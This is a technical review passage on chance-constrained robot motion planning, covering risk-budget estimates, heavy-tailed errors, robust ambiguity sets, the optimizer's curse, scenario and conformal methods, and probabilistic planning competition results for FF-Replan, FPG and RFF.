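For a simple robot in a plane, the true risk averaged 1.01%, but adding up the step risks gave 22.7% and multiplying the chances of survival gave 20.4%. For a robot with momentum in three dimensions, the true risk was 0.66% and the two estimates were 12.3% and 11.7%. A more refined formula adjusts each step's risk for having survived the earlier ones, approximating the survivors' positions with a bell curve. It gave 2.04% in the first case, twice the true risk, and 0.59% in the second, about a tenth too low. On other paths it was wrong by a factor of five or more. The plain sum never underestimates the combined risk at the points it checks, but the refined formula has no such guarantee.

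Frey and colleagues estimate collision risk by adding up the probability that a robot moves from a safe position into a collision during each time interval. A robot that would stay in contact with a wall for fifty time steps therefore adds to the total once instead of fifty times. They tested this estimate on a simulated car in 50 random environments with a risk budget of 10%. The true risk averaged 3.2%. Their estimate was 0.6 percentage points too high on average, while the sum of the collision probabilities at every time step was 48 points too high. In a typical case, their estimate was off by 41% of the true value and the sum by a factor of more than ten. Their method was also over 100 times as fast as simulating 1,000 trips. However, in 14% of cases it understated the risk by more than 5% of the true value, so a planner that relies on it can exceed its risk budget.

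These results seem to contradict the claim by Ono and colleagues that the union bound loses very little in practice. The results differ mainly because of the time steps. Ono's vehicle crossed the square in ten steps, each about fourteen times as long as the standard deviation of a single disturbance, so a collision at one step barely changed the chance of a collision at the next. Janson and colleagues checked roughly 70 to 110 points per path, close enough together that collisions at neighbouring points were often the same collision.

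### What caution costs

Janson and colleagues note that even a large overestimate of risk may lengthen a path only slightly, because Gaussian margins grow slowly as the permitted risk shrinks. If the delivery robot's planner overstated the risk 22-fold, the robot would have to keep 33.2 cm from the wall instead of 23.3 cm.

The objective value that a planner minimizes jumps when a lower risk limit widens the safety margin enough to close off a route. Ono and colleagues simulated a vehicle that could take a narrow passage or a detour around an obstacle. With a permitted risk of 10%, it took the passage, and the objective value was 1.21. At 1%, it took the detour, and the value tripled to 3.64. Reducing the permitted risk to 0.1% raised the value by only another 5%, to 3.84.

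In simulated flights around no-fly zones, a risk-bounded planner's costs were 11% to 14% higher than those of a planner that ignored uncertainty, but the latter had a 23% to 37% probability of entering the zones. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to inspect another object without entering a zone around it. The violation rate stayed within every risk budget tested. The strictest budget required no extra fuel or manoeuvres, which the paper attributes to the particular geometry.

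A margin can also leave the planner without a plan. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) sets its margins from observed prediction errors, and acknowledges that the planner may then find no solution to a problem that has one. It reports how often the planner finds a plan separately from how often those plans succeed. Both rates matter, because a planner that finds plans only for easy problems can still have a high success rate on those plans.

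### Whether planners spend the whole budget

Planners with good risk estimates often use nearly all of the risk they are allowed. Ono and colleagues tested their optimized planner on one route with limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% on the probability of failing to avoid obstacles, and its plans had failure probabilities of 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%. Janson and colleagues designed their method to approach the limit. It enlarges every obstacle, plans a path, estimates the risk by simulation, and adjusts the enlargement until the risk is as close to the target as possible.

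Some plans used much less risk than their budget allowed. In the simulated flights, the risk of entering a no-fly zone was under 0.003%, with a budget of 0.01%. The plans that Frey and colleagues tested used about a third of their 10% budget on average, presumably because in many environments the optimizer found no better path nearby that used more.

Ono and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated approach of a cargo spacecraft to the International Space Station. The spacecraft had to stay where its laser navigation works and reach each waypoint, and they allowed a failure probability of up to 0.5% for each requirement. A conventional path through the centre of the safe zone had a failure probability below one in a million for each. The planner's path had failure probabilities of 0.24% and 0.29%, and saved 11.9 kg of fuel on a 16.5-tonne vehicle. Failure here doesn't mean hitting the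 station, but the planner still raised the risk more than 2,000-fold for a small fuel saving.

A designer should therefore treat δ as roughly the risk the robot will run, even though it is formally an upper limit. The older methods' caution was wasteful, but it also provided an unplanned safety margin. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day with a 1% risk limit and the failure rates from the random-obstacle test. Switching from an equal split of the risk to an optimized one would raise failures from about one every five days to nearly ten a day, with δ unchanged. The designer could lower δ and still keep most of the efficiency, since a stricter limit usually adds little to the path unless it closes a route. Running close to the limit also leaves little room for errors in the assumed probabilities, which none of these Monte Carlo checks can detect.

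### Robot arms and rovers

Recent planners apply risk budgets to more complicated machines. The planner in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (Dawson, Jasour and colleagues, 2023) allows for errors in both the obstacles' positions and the robot's movement. In simulations, it was faster than earlier risk-aware planners and produced safer paths.

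*Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) presents a method for a robot arm that replans as it works. The method divides the total allowed collision probability among the planning cycles, so the user has to guess the maximum number of cycles in advance. With a 1% total and a guess of 100, an equal split allows 0.01% per cycle. If the task takes 150 cycles, the bound on the total rises to 1.5%, and if it takes 20, the arm has been more cautious than necessary. The researchers also had a real arm tie steel reinforcing bars, which shows that the method runs on hardware but doesn't test whether it keeps the collision probability that low.

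In *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments*, Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka (2026) planned routes for a small Leo rover among obstacles on loose ground. A planner that considered only control effort chose a path between two high-risk obstacles, with a reported "joint collision risk" of 0.94. Refining that path reduced the risk to 0.29. When the planner also considered risk, it chose a different route, which had a risk of 0.006 after refinement. The two refined paths required similar control effort, 18.6 and 18.4 respectively.

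These figures are scores, not collision rates. At a distance d from an obstacle's edge, the score is exp(−d²/2σ²), where the user chooses σ. At two standard deviations the score is 13.5%, whereas the chance of a Gaussian error that large in the obstacle's direction is 2.3%. Kelkar and colleagues then combine the scores as if every point on the path were an independent risk. Ten points at that distance give a joint score of 77%, and dividing the same path into more points would raise it. The scores can still rank routes, and the change of route looks like a real improvement. On hardware, the rover used a motion-capture system to locate itself and followed its path with a typical error of 6 cm despite wheel slip. That result supports the tracking controller but isn't evidence that the collision risk was 0.6%.

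Zhong and colleagues include the expected spread of final positions around the goal in the planner's objective, instead of requiring a minimum probability of reaching the goal. Such a minimum may rule out every plan if it is too high, and if it is low, the objective doesn't favor plans that exceed it. They prove that reducing the spread raises a lower bound on the probability of success. Their planner reached its goals more often than the alternatives in simulation and in trials where a real robot pushed objects. Their formulation still sets a fixed limit on collision risk at each moment, so the objective doesn't favor plans that reduce the risk below that limit.

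## What happens when the assumed probabilities are wrong

In the simulations by Ono, Janson and their colleagues, the errors came from the same distribution that the planner assumed. A real robot's errors come from worn wheels, dirty sensors and unpredictable people, and nobody knows the exact distribution of those errors.

Planners often assume errors are Gaussian because the sum of independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so a linear model can predict many steps ahead with only a mean and a covariance. The central limit theorem partly justifies this assumption, since the sum of many small independent errors is close to Gaussian. But the approximation is better near the middle of the curve than in the tail, which is the part a chance constraint depends on.

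### Small risk budgets depend on the tail

Suppose the delivery robot's position error has the 10 cm standard deviation its planner assumes, but follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Like a Gaussian, this distribution has a single central peak, but very large errors are far more common.

| Risk budget δ | Gaussian margin | Actual risk at that margin | Margin the t distribution needs | Margin that covers any distribution |
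|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.4 cm | 3.3% | 13.6 cm | 43.6 cm |
| 1% | 23.3 cm | 1.4% | 26.2 cm | 99.5 cm |
| 0.1% | 30.9 cm | 0.64% | 59 cm | 3.2 m |
| One in a million | 47.5 cm | 0.19% | 6 m | 100 m |

When δ, the allowed probability of touching the wall, is 5%, the Gaussian margin is wider than necessary, and at 1% the error is modest. At one in a million, the robot touches the wall 1,900 times as often as allowed. Cutting δ from 1% to one in a million therefore reduces the probability of contact sevenfold, rather than the 10,000-fold a designer would expect.

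Ordinary test data would not reveal the problem. A thousand measured errors would include about ten from the worst 1%, enough for a rough check of the 1% margin, but almost certainly none from the worst millionth. At that level, the computed risk is an extrapolation from the curve the designer chose. Naive discounting has the same problem. An error of ten standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 10²³ under a Gaussian and 1 in 4,800 under the t distribution. An agent with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would therefore ignore the error under the Gaussian but count it under the t distribution.

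*The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) proves how the safety margin needed for high reliability depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the tail falls off as a power of the error's size, doubling the margin divides the risk by a roughly constant factor, which is eight for the robot's t distribution. Under a Gaussian, doubling the margin from 23.3 cm to 46.5 cm would cut the risk from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

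When a problem has many random quantities, such as the demand for electricity in different towns, the tails of the individual quantities determine how fast the cost grows as δ shrinks. A mistake about how the quantities vary together changes the cost by at most a constant factor, but it can still lead to a plan that breaks the constraint.

### Planning for many distributions at once

A distributionally robust constraint requires the plan to be safe under every distribution in some set 𝒫, called the ambiguity set:

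P(g(x, w) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for every P in 𝒫

The simplest ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Cantelli's inequality states that an error exceeds its mean by k standard deviations or more with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to δ gives

k = √((1 − δ)/δ)

which is 9.95 for δ = 1%, against 2.33 for a Gaussian. The last column of the table uses this formula. No smaller margin would work for every distribution in the set. An error that is 99.5 cm towards the wall one time in a hundred, and otherwise about 1 cm away from it, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm.

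*Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* uses a Cantelli bound for obstacles of uncertain size, shape or position. The bound's guarantee depends on the assumed mean and variance being correct. Because it must hold even for very odd distributions with that mean and variance, the safety margin can be much larger than necessary. One of the paper's examples is a sphere whose radius is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 2. Applying the bound to this sphere with a 1% limit keeps the robot 3.3 units from the centre, even though the sphere never extends beyond 2. The bound also covers only the obstacles, while a neural network trained in simulation predicts where the arm itself will be.

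A Wasserstein ambiguity set uses more of the data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Moving 1% of the probability by a metre, for example, gives an average of 1 cm. The planner treats its samples as a provisional distribution and plans for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of it. More samples justify a smaller ρ, whereas the Cantelli margin stays the same however much data there is.

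However, even a small radius allows large changes to rare events. With ρ = 1 mm, the set includes a distribution that moves the worst 1% of cases 10 cm closer to the wall, and another that moves the worst millionth a kilometre closer. The robot needs a margin of about CVaR_δ + ρ/δ. If the provisional distribution is the Gaussian, this margin is 36.7 cm at 1% and over a kilometre at one in a million, unless the designer can put a hard limit on the size of the error.

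In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) assume such a limit and calculate how large the radius of a Wasserstein set must be to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. To their knowledge, all earlier sampling-based planners that used these sets left the radius as a setting to tune, which gives up the guarantee. But their method used 100 million samples, which would take a robot more than three years to collect at one run per second.

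One study compared its Wasserstein planner with two moment-based planners, which use only means and covariances, running each 100 times per environment with a limit of 300 seconds. In open spaces, all of them found paths. With Gaussian noise, neither moment-based planner ever got through a gap of width 0.3, while the best version of the Wasserstein planner always did. With non-Gaussian noise, the moment-based planners failed even at a width of 0.5. Among randomly placed obstacles, they found a path in 3% and 9% of runs, against 76% for the Wasserstein planner. The Wasserstein plans then succeeded in 99% to 100% of simulated trips. These tests show the benefit of learning a distribution's shape, but they do not include heavy tails, because the Gaussian noise was cut off at four standard deviations and the non-Gaussian noise was also bounded.

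Deo and Murthy show that a badly chosen ambiguity set can make high reliability unaffordable. With Wasserstein or moment-based sets, the cost grows at least roughly as a power of 1/δ, even if the true errors are Gaussian and much slower growth would be enough. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, do no better. In a simulated supply network with 5 factories and 50 distribution centres, a Kullback–Leibler set raised the cost of 95% reliability by 33% when demand had light tails and by 235% when it had heavy ones. At 99.2% reliability, the increases were 120% and 9,067%.

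The extra cost is wasteful only if the baseline distribution was right. A set of possible distributions that fixes each quantity's individual distribution, and leaves open only how the quantities vary together, keeps the cost within a constant factor of the optimum. But the designer must then know the tails of the individual distributions, which are often uncertain.

### Why optimizers find plans with underestimated risk

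Errors in a risk estimate do more damage when an optimizer uses it to choose a plan. Suppose the delivery robot is allowed a collision risk of at most 1%, and each of ten possible shortcuts has a true risk of 2%. The robot simulates 100 trips along each shortcut and accepts any with at most one collision. Each shortcut has a 40% chance of passing. If the ten sets of simulations are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%, so the robot almost always takes a shortcut with twice the permitted risk. With 1,000 trips per shortcut and the same 1% cutoff, the chance that at least one passes falls to about 10%.

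Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the term to Smith and Winkler and explains the effect with Jensen's inequality. Write r̂(x) for an estimate of plan x's cost or risk that is right on average, and r(x) for the true value. Then

E[min r̂(x)] ≤ min r(x)

because the minimum picks out whichever plan happened to get a low estimate. More data shrinks the bias, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability of an over-optimistic estimate does not vanish as the sample grows. Sampling noise is not the only source of such errors, either. If a map wrongly shows a blocked alcove as clear, a search for the shortest safe path is drawn to the alcove.

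Deo and Murthy measured the effect in a version of their network with 30 distribution centres. They used 1,000 demand samples from the true distribution to search for the cheapest plan that met a reliability target on those samples. They then calculated each plan's true reliability and averaged the results over 32 repetitions.

| Target reliability | True reliability, light-tailed demand, one joint constraint | True reliability, heavy-tailed demand, separate constraints |
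|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.3% | 87.8% |
| 99% | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| 99.999% | 97.0% | 99.6% |

At the 99% target, the plans for light-tailed demand failed nearly five times as often as permitted. Beyond 99.9%, raising the target barely helped, because 1,000 samples are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. The two columns also differ in how the constraints combine, so comparing them does not show that heavy tails reduce the bias.

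One remedy is to solve the problem for an easy reliability target and scale up the solution. Multiplying all the capacities in the plan for 80% by 2.5 reduced the true failure rate to about 9 in 100,000 for light-tailed demand, at a cost close to the lowest possible. This avoids fitting the plan to a handful of extreme samples, but it relies on the tail continuing in a regular way beyond the data. The scaled-up plan's reliability can't be confirmed from the samples.

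A planner that chooses from a fixed list of options can correct for the effect of selection. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) consider choices such as a maintenance schedule with limited crew-hours. In their experiments, several strategies whose average cost was within the budget had more than a fifth of their cost distribution above it. Across five test environments, a rule based on point estimates exceeded the budget, while a chance-constrained rule stayed within it but gave up some of the benefit.

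They also prove a bound on the overrun probability that holds for every strategy on the list at once and grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. With a standard bound of this type, a planner needs about 106,000 independent samples per option to estimate the risks of ten options to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. For 1,000 options, it needs about 198,000 per option. A list 100 times longer therefore requires less than twice as many samples per option, but estimating small risks accurately takes many samples even for a short list.

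### The scenario approach

The scenario approach builds the correction into the number of samples. The planner draws N samples of the uncertainty, requires its plan to satisfy the constraint in all of them, and optimizes. If the problem is convex and the plan has d adjustable numbers, then

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

guarantees that the plan's true probability of violation is at most ε, except with probability β that the sample was unrepresentative. For ε = 1%, β = one in a million and d = 10, the planner needs about 4,800 samples.

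The formula includes d because at most d of the samples determine the solution of a convex problem. Removing any of the others would leave the plan unchanged, so the optimizer can tailor the plan only to those samples, and the rest act as a test. The guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution's shape, but it applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. Samples from a Gaussian simulator therefore guarantee safety only against Gaussian errors.

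The main costs are data and caution. For a risk of one in a million, the same formula requires about 48 million samples. In the 1% example, the plan's violation probability averages at most about 0.2%, so the robot gives up efficiency for safety it did not ask for. To reduce this caution, the planner can discard k samples and satisfy only the rest. It may pick the ones whose removal helps its objective most, provided that the final plan violates every sample it discarded and that

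C(k+d−1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k+d−1

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The factor in front of the sum accounts for the planner's freedom to choose what it discards. With 20,000 samples and the other numbers as before, it may discard about 80, or 0.4%. A planner that simply discarded the worst 1% would drop 200 and have no such guarantee. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (2017) likewise warns that a plan based on the best choice of discarded samples can do poorly on new ones unless the sample is large.

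Ono and colleagues tested a planner with 100 samples, and its plans far exceeded their risk limit. The formula doesn't cover this planner because obstacles usually make a problem non-convex.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a safety margin. One example is the version in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, with 100 past planning problems and a permitted failure rate of 10%.

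1. For each problem, the researchers carry out several plans that should work according to an approximate model, and record how far the real robot strays from the predicted path at worst.
2. They sort the 100 results from smallest to largest and take the 91st as the margin.
3. The planner shrinks the free space and the goal by that margin, and then plans as if the model were exact.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past problems and the new one is equally likely. The new problem's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the margin. This holds for any distribution of errors and even for a poor model, though a poor model makes the margin wide. But lowering the limit to 1% requires at least 99 past problems, and lowering it to one in a million requires at least 999,999.

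The guarantee holds on average over problems. If one delivery in ten goes to a cluttered loading dock and the rest go along empty corridors, a robot that fails at the dock every time can still satisfy a 90% guarantee. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails if conditions change, for instance if the robot collected its data on dry floors and now drives on wet ones.

In theory, each recorded error is the largest across all plans that look feasible under the model. The researchers could not test every such plan, so they tested ten per problem, and an optimizer may later choose a plan with a larger error than any of those ten.

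In their simulations, the method still exceeded its reliability targets. They planned for a small flying robot using a learned model trained without the random disturbances in the test. When the planner ignored the model's errors, it completed the task in about 55% of cases. With a margin set for 90% reliability, every plan it returned succeeded, and with a margin set for 30%, about 80% did. In a second test, a simulated car moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted, and the completion rate again exceeded the target at every level. But the test problems came from the same distribution as the calibration problems, so these results do not show what happens when that distribution shifts.

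### Tests with the wrong uncertainty

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* tests such errors in simulation. A robot drove 36 metres along a corridor among pedestrians, with a 5% limit on collision risk at each time step. The researchers gave the robot overstated or understated figures for the uncertainty in its location and in the pedestrians' movements, and ran each combination at least 100 times. The results in the densest crowd were as follows.

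| Location uncertainty | Pedestrian uncertainty | Average predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated | Understated | 0.09% | 4.8% | 87.7% |
| Overstated | Understated | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47.3% |
| Understated | Overstated | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95.4% |
| Overstated | Overstated | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67.3% |

A collision here means the robot came closer to a person than the sum of their assumed radii. The figures include only runs that reached the goal. Collisions were more common than the robot predicted in every combination, and about 50 times as common when both uncertainties were understated. The planner satisfied its constraint by a wide margin under the assumed probabilities, so a stricter limit would probably have changed little.

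Assuming too much uncertainty was not reliably safer. Overstating only the pedestrian uncertainty gave the highest success rate but slowed the robot down. Overstating the location uncertainty as well made the robot faster and less successful. The researchers attribute this to probability dilution, in which a wider spread lowers the computed risk at any one place. Better estimates did not always lead to more success, either. With default settings, the robot reached the goal in 78% of runs, fewer than when both uncertainties were understated. The researchers leave tests on physical robots to future work.

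### Events outside the model

Besides misjudging how often a rare event happens, a planner can leave an event out altogether. In *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026), planners that checked their chance constraint only at fixed time steps often violated it between those steps. In the most constrained of four simulated environments, none of their plans satisfied the constraint throughout, while planners that modelled continuous time kept within the limit.

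This omission is easy to repair, since the equations already describe the motion between steps. Others are not. The delivery robot's model includes slipping wheels but not a glass door that its laser can't see. Let q be the probability that a trip involves something outside the model, and f the probability that the robot then fails. Its total risk is

(1 − q) × (risk within the model) + q × f

The constraint limits only the risk from events in the model. If one trip in 1,000 involves an unmodelled event and half of those trips end in a collision, the total risk is at least 0.05%, or 500 times a limit of one in a million. Lowering δ does not reduce the risk from unmodelled events, and can increase it if the wider margins send the robot along the corridor with the glass door.

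Robust ambiguity sets help only if the event changes a quantity that the model contains. A larger assumed position error may keep the robot away from a known wall, but it can't create a margin around a glass door that isn't on the map. Methods based on real trips have an advantage here because they count a collision with the door as a failure even if nobody anticipated glass doors. However, the event still has to appear in the data. If it affects one trip in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 calibration trips will miss it.

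The designer also can't estimate q from the model, because the model assigns these events no probability. Reducing the harm requires protection that doesn't depend on a prediction, such as a low speed limit or a bumper that cuts the motors on contact.

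## Results from probabilistic planning competitions

Determinization deliberately removes outcomes from a planner's model, including some that the designer knows to be common. The best-known test of this approach is the International Planning Competition, which added a track for problems with random outcomes in 2004. The organizers run each planner many times on problems it has not seen and record how often it reaches the goal and, for some problems, the total cost of its actions.

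### How FF-Replan works

FF-Replan, the replanner by Yoon and colleagues, starts from a description that lists each action's possible outcomes and their probabilities.

1. It rewrites the actions so that every outcome is certain. The most-likely-outcome version keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. The all-outcomes version turns each outcome into a separate action.
2. It gives the rewritten problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, which returns a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.
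3. It stores each state it expects to pass through, together with the action planned there, and carries out the first action.
4. It observes the state it has actually reached. If that state is in its store, it takes the stored action. Otherwise it goes back to step 2 and plans from where it is.

In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, the planner has to stack blocks in a given order. In the 2004 version, a block slips and falls onto the table 25% of the time. The most-likely-outcome version plans as if blocks never slip. When a block does slip, the planner replans and picks it up again, which takes a few extra moves.

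The all-outcomes version keeps the slip but discards its probability, so FF can choose whichever outcome suits its plan. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, picking it up and putting it down. A slip during the pick-up gets the block there in one, so FF can plan to drop it. In Blocksworld problems from 2006, the all-outcomes version took 73 actions per successful run, against 44 for the most-likely-outcome version and 37 for an entrant that solved every problem. Plans that rely on slips are probably part of the reason. FF is again exploiting an error in its model, though here the only harm is wasted actions.

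### A trip with and without spare tyres

Suppose a car with no spare tyre has to reach a town. Each drive from one place to the next ends in a flat tyre 20% of the time, and a car with a flat can't leave until it gets a new tyre. The short route takes three drives and passes through two villages that have no spares. The long route takes five drives and passes through four villages, each with a spare.

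The most-likely-outcome version assumes that tyres never go flat, so it takes the short route. It arrives if the car has no flat in either village, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A flat on arrival in the town doesn't matter. The all-outcomes version also takes the short route, because it can pick "drive without a flat" three times in a row. The optimal policy takes the long route, changes the tyre when necessary, and always arrives.

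After a flat on the short route, FF-Replan looks for a new plan but none exists, because it has reached a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. If the villages on the short route had spares, FF-Replan would always arrive, even though its model would be just as wrong about flats.

The 2004 competition included a larger problem of this kind, called Tireworld, with a 15% chance of a flat on each drive. The track's organizers calculated in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) that a replanner would take the direct nine-drive route and succeed 0.85⁹ ≈ 23% of the time. The best policy makes detours to collect spares and succeeds just over 57% of the time. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts (23%). The planner mGPT, which takes probabilities into account, reached it in 16.

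### The 2004 competition

Ten planners from seven groups competed on 20 problems. Fourteen were versions of Blocksworld or Boxworld, a delivery problem in which a truck ends up in the wrong city 20% of the time. Neither has dead ends. FF-Replan, which won the competition overall, entered in its most-likely-outcome version. It reached the goal in all 30 attempts on 12 of the 14 problems, and no other general-purpose planner did so on more than five.

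The results on the other six problems were very different. The table gives successes out of 30, including those of the all-outcomes version, which Yoon and colleagues tested afterwards.

| Problem | Source of uncertainty | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | Best other general planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | Blocks may destroy what they are put on | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Fileworld | Each file's folder is random | 14 | 29 | 30 |
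| Tireworld | Flat tyres | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Tireworld with roadside help | Flat tyres, repairable at a high price | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Towers of Hanoise | Dropped discs are lost for good | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Zeno Travel | Most attempts have no effect | 0 | 30 | 30 |

(The first Tireworld row leaves out a planner that scored 30 because a server bug let it take forbidden actions.)

In Zeno Travel, an attempt to finish boarding a plane succeeds one time in 20. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so in the determinized model nobody boards and FF finds no plan. This is the reverse of the flat tyre, because the ignored 5% is the outcome the planner needs. The all-outcomes version keeps trying until it succeeds. The organizers had forgotten to penalize actions, so there was no penalty for repeated attempts.

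Younes and colleagues designed several of these problems to defeat replanners. In Exploding Blocksworld, each undetonated block has a 30% chance of detonating when the planner puts it down, which destroys whatever is underneath. A planner that starts by unstacking seven blocks onto the table, a standard opening in Blocksworld, destroys the table 92% of the time. The best policy detonates blocks on top of blocks it doesn't need and succeeds 49% of the time. FF-Replan succeeded 10% of the time. No other entrant succeeded at all, but four of the other five general planners in the organizers' comparison didn't attempt the problem, so the result is limited evidence for replanning.

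A planner that ignores an outcome can also reach the goal in every trial and still score poorly. FF-Replan did so in the Tireworld problem with roadside help. Each call for help subtracted as many points as reaching the goal earned, and FF-Replan did not earn a positive score. Younes and colleagues calculated that driving the direct route and calling for help after every flat would score −29 on average, compared with almost 45 for the best policy.

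They attribute FF-Replan's victory mainly to the disproportionate number of ordinary planning problems with some noise added. In a separate ranking on the six problems in the table, it finished behind four other planners, although the top one benefited from the server bug.

### Later tests on the 2006 problems

FF-Replan didn't enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues later ran both versions of it on the competition's problems. The problems came from nine domains (types of problem), with 15 problems per domain and 30 attempts per problem. FPG, the official winner, learns a policy by gradually adjusting it. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

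| Domain | Dead ends? | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | FPG | Best of the other three entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 77 | 86 | 63 | 100 |
| Elevators | No | 93 | 93 | 76 | 100 |
| Random | No | 73 | 100 | 65 | 5 |
| Zeno World | No | 7 | 100 | 27 | 7 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 52 | 52 | 43 | 31 |
| Drive | Yes | 0 | 71 | 56 | 9 |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 0 | 54 | 23 | 0 |
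| Schedule | Yes | 0 | 51 | 54 | 1 |
| Tireworld | Yes | 69 | 82 | 75 | 91 |

Averaged over the nine domains, the all-outcomes version succeeded 77% of the time, FPG 54% and the most-likely-outcome version 41%. The all-outcomes version, which beat the 2006 entrants, keeps improbable outcomes and ignores how improbable they are, while the most-likely-outcome version works like a probability cutoff and would have lost to the winner, FPG. Both versions use FF in the same way and differ only in how they treat outcomes, so this is close to a controlled experiment on how dropping improbable outcomes affects the success rate.

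Dead ends hurt the all-outcomes version more than they hurt FPG. Its average was 95% in the domains without dead ends and 62% in those with them, while FPG's averages were 58% and 50%. But it still beat FPG in four of the five domains with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues credit its speed, which let it handle problems too large for planners that reason about probabilities. They also found some dangers were mild. Exploding Blocksworld was much easier than in 2004, because a destroyed table no longer ended the attempt immediately. Many Tireworld problems needed no careful choice of route, and on some that did, FF-Replan seems to have succeeded by luck.

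### When ignoring outcomes fails

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, defined a class of problems that they called probabilistically interesting, on which a planner that determinizes loses information it needs. The post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their conditions informally:

- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
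- Where the paths divide, the planner's choice of action affects which one it is likely to follow.
- There is a dead end that the planner can avoid, or at least make less likely, by choosing one action over another, and both actions leave some chance of reaching the goal.

The last condition excludes Blocksworld, where the planner can always pick up a dropped block. It also excludes problems where every action is equally dangerous, because a better model wouldn't lead to a better choice. The car's trip meets all three conditions.

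Little and Thiebaux give the example of a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work, while climbing down is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action ignores the fall and chooses to climb down. It would do the same if the chance of falling were 49%, but at 51% it would ignore the safe landing instead and call for help. Raising the estimated risk by two percentage points would therefore raise the person's chance of survival from 51% to 100%.

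The all-outcomes version also climbs down, because it can choose the safe landing as the outcome. A variant gives each outcome a weight of −log p, where p is its probability, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the most probable single sequence of events. This variant calls for help, because a certain outcome has zero weight.

But it fails on the car's trip because it compares single sequences of events. The chance of no flats is 0.8³ = 51% on the short route and 0.8⁵ = 33% on the long one, so it picks the short route. The long route is safer because many different sequences on it end well.

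### Repairs

Yoon and colleagues tried a simple fix called policy rollout. The planner simulates each possible first action many times, using FF-Replan to choose the later actions, and compares the average results. This adds one step of reasoning about chance. A prototype improved significantly on FF-Replan in a test on the 2006 Exploding Blocksworld problems.

Hindsight optimization samples many possible futures. For each one, the planner draws random numbers that fix in advance how each action will turn out at each time step, then solves the resulting deterministic problem. Unlike in all-outcomes determinization, the planner can't choose the outcomes of its actions, but it still plans within each future using knowledge of outcomes that it wouldn't have when acting.

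The planner's choice depends on how it combines the futures. In the version that Yoon and colleagues outline, it takes the action that most often comes first in the separate plans. For the car, the short route works in 64% of futures, and FF picks it in all of those because it is shorter. FF picks the long route only in the other 36%, so the planner sends the car down the short route. If the planner instead compares how often each route succeeds across all the futures, it takes the long route, which succeeds in 100% of them, compared with 64% for the short one.

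RFF, which won the 2008 competition, plans for unexpected outcomes before it acts. According to Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter's *RFF*, the planner starts with a plan for the most likely outcomes, then finds the states that its actions could lead to but for which it has no planned action. FF makes a plan from each of these states, and RFF adds those plans to its policy. RFF repeats this until the probability of reaching a state with no planned action falls below a threshold. It estimates that probability by simulating the policy many times.

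Suppose the short road is closed. The initial plan for the long route assumes no flats, but the probability of a flat in at least one of the four villages is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. For each village, RFF then adds a plan to fit the local spare and drive on if the car has a flat there. Those plans assume no further flats, so the policy now lacks a planned action only if the car has at least two flats, which has a probability of 18%. With a threshold of 20%, RFF would stop adding plans at this point.

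This cutoff is more careful than dropping outcomes one at a time because it limits their total probability, so splitting an outcome into several less likely ones doesn't bring it under the threshold. But it limits the probability of having to replan, not the probability of failing to reach the goal. On the short route, FF has no plan to add after a flat tire, and Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues acknowledge that RFF does not handle dead ends.

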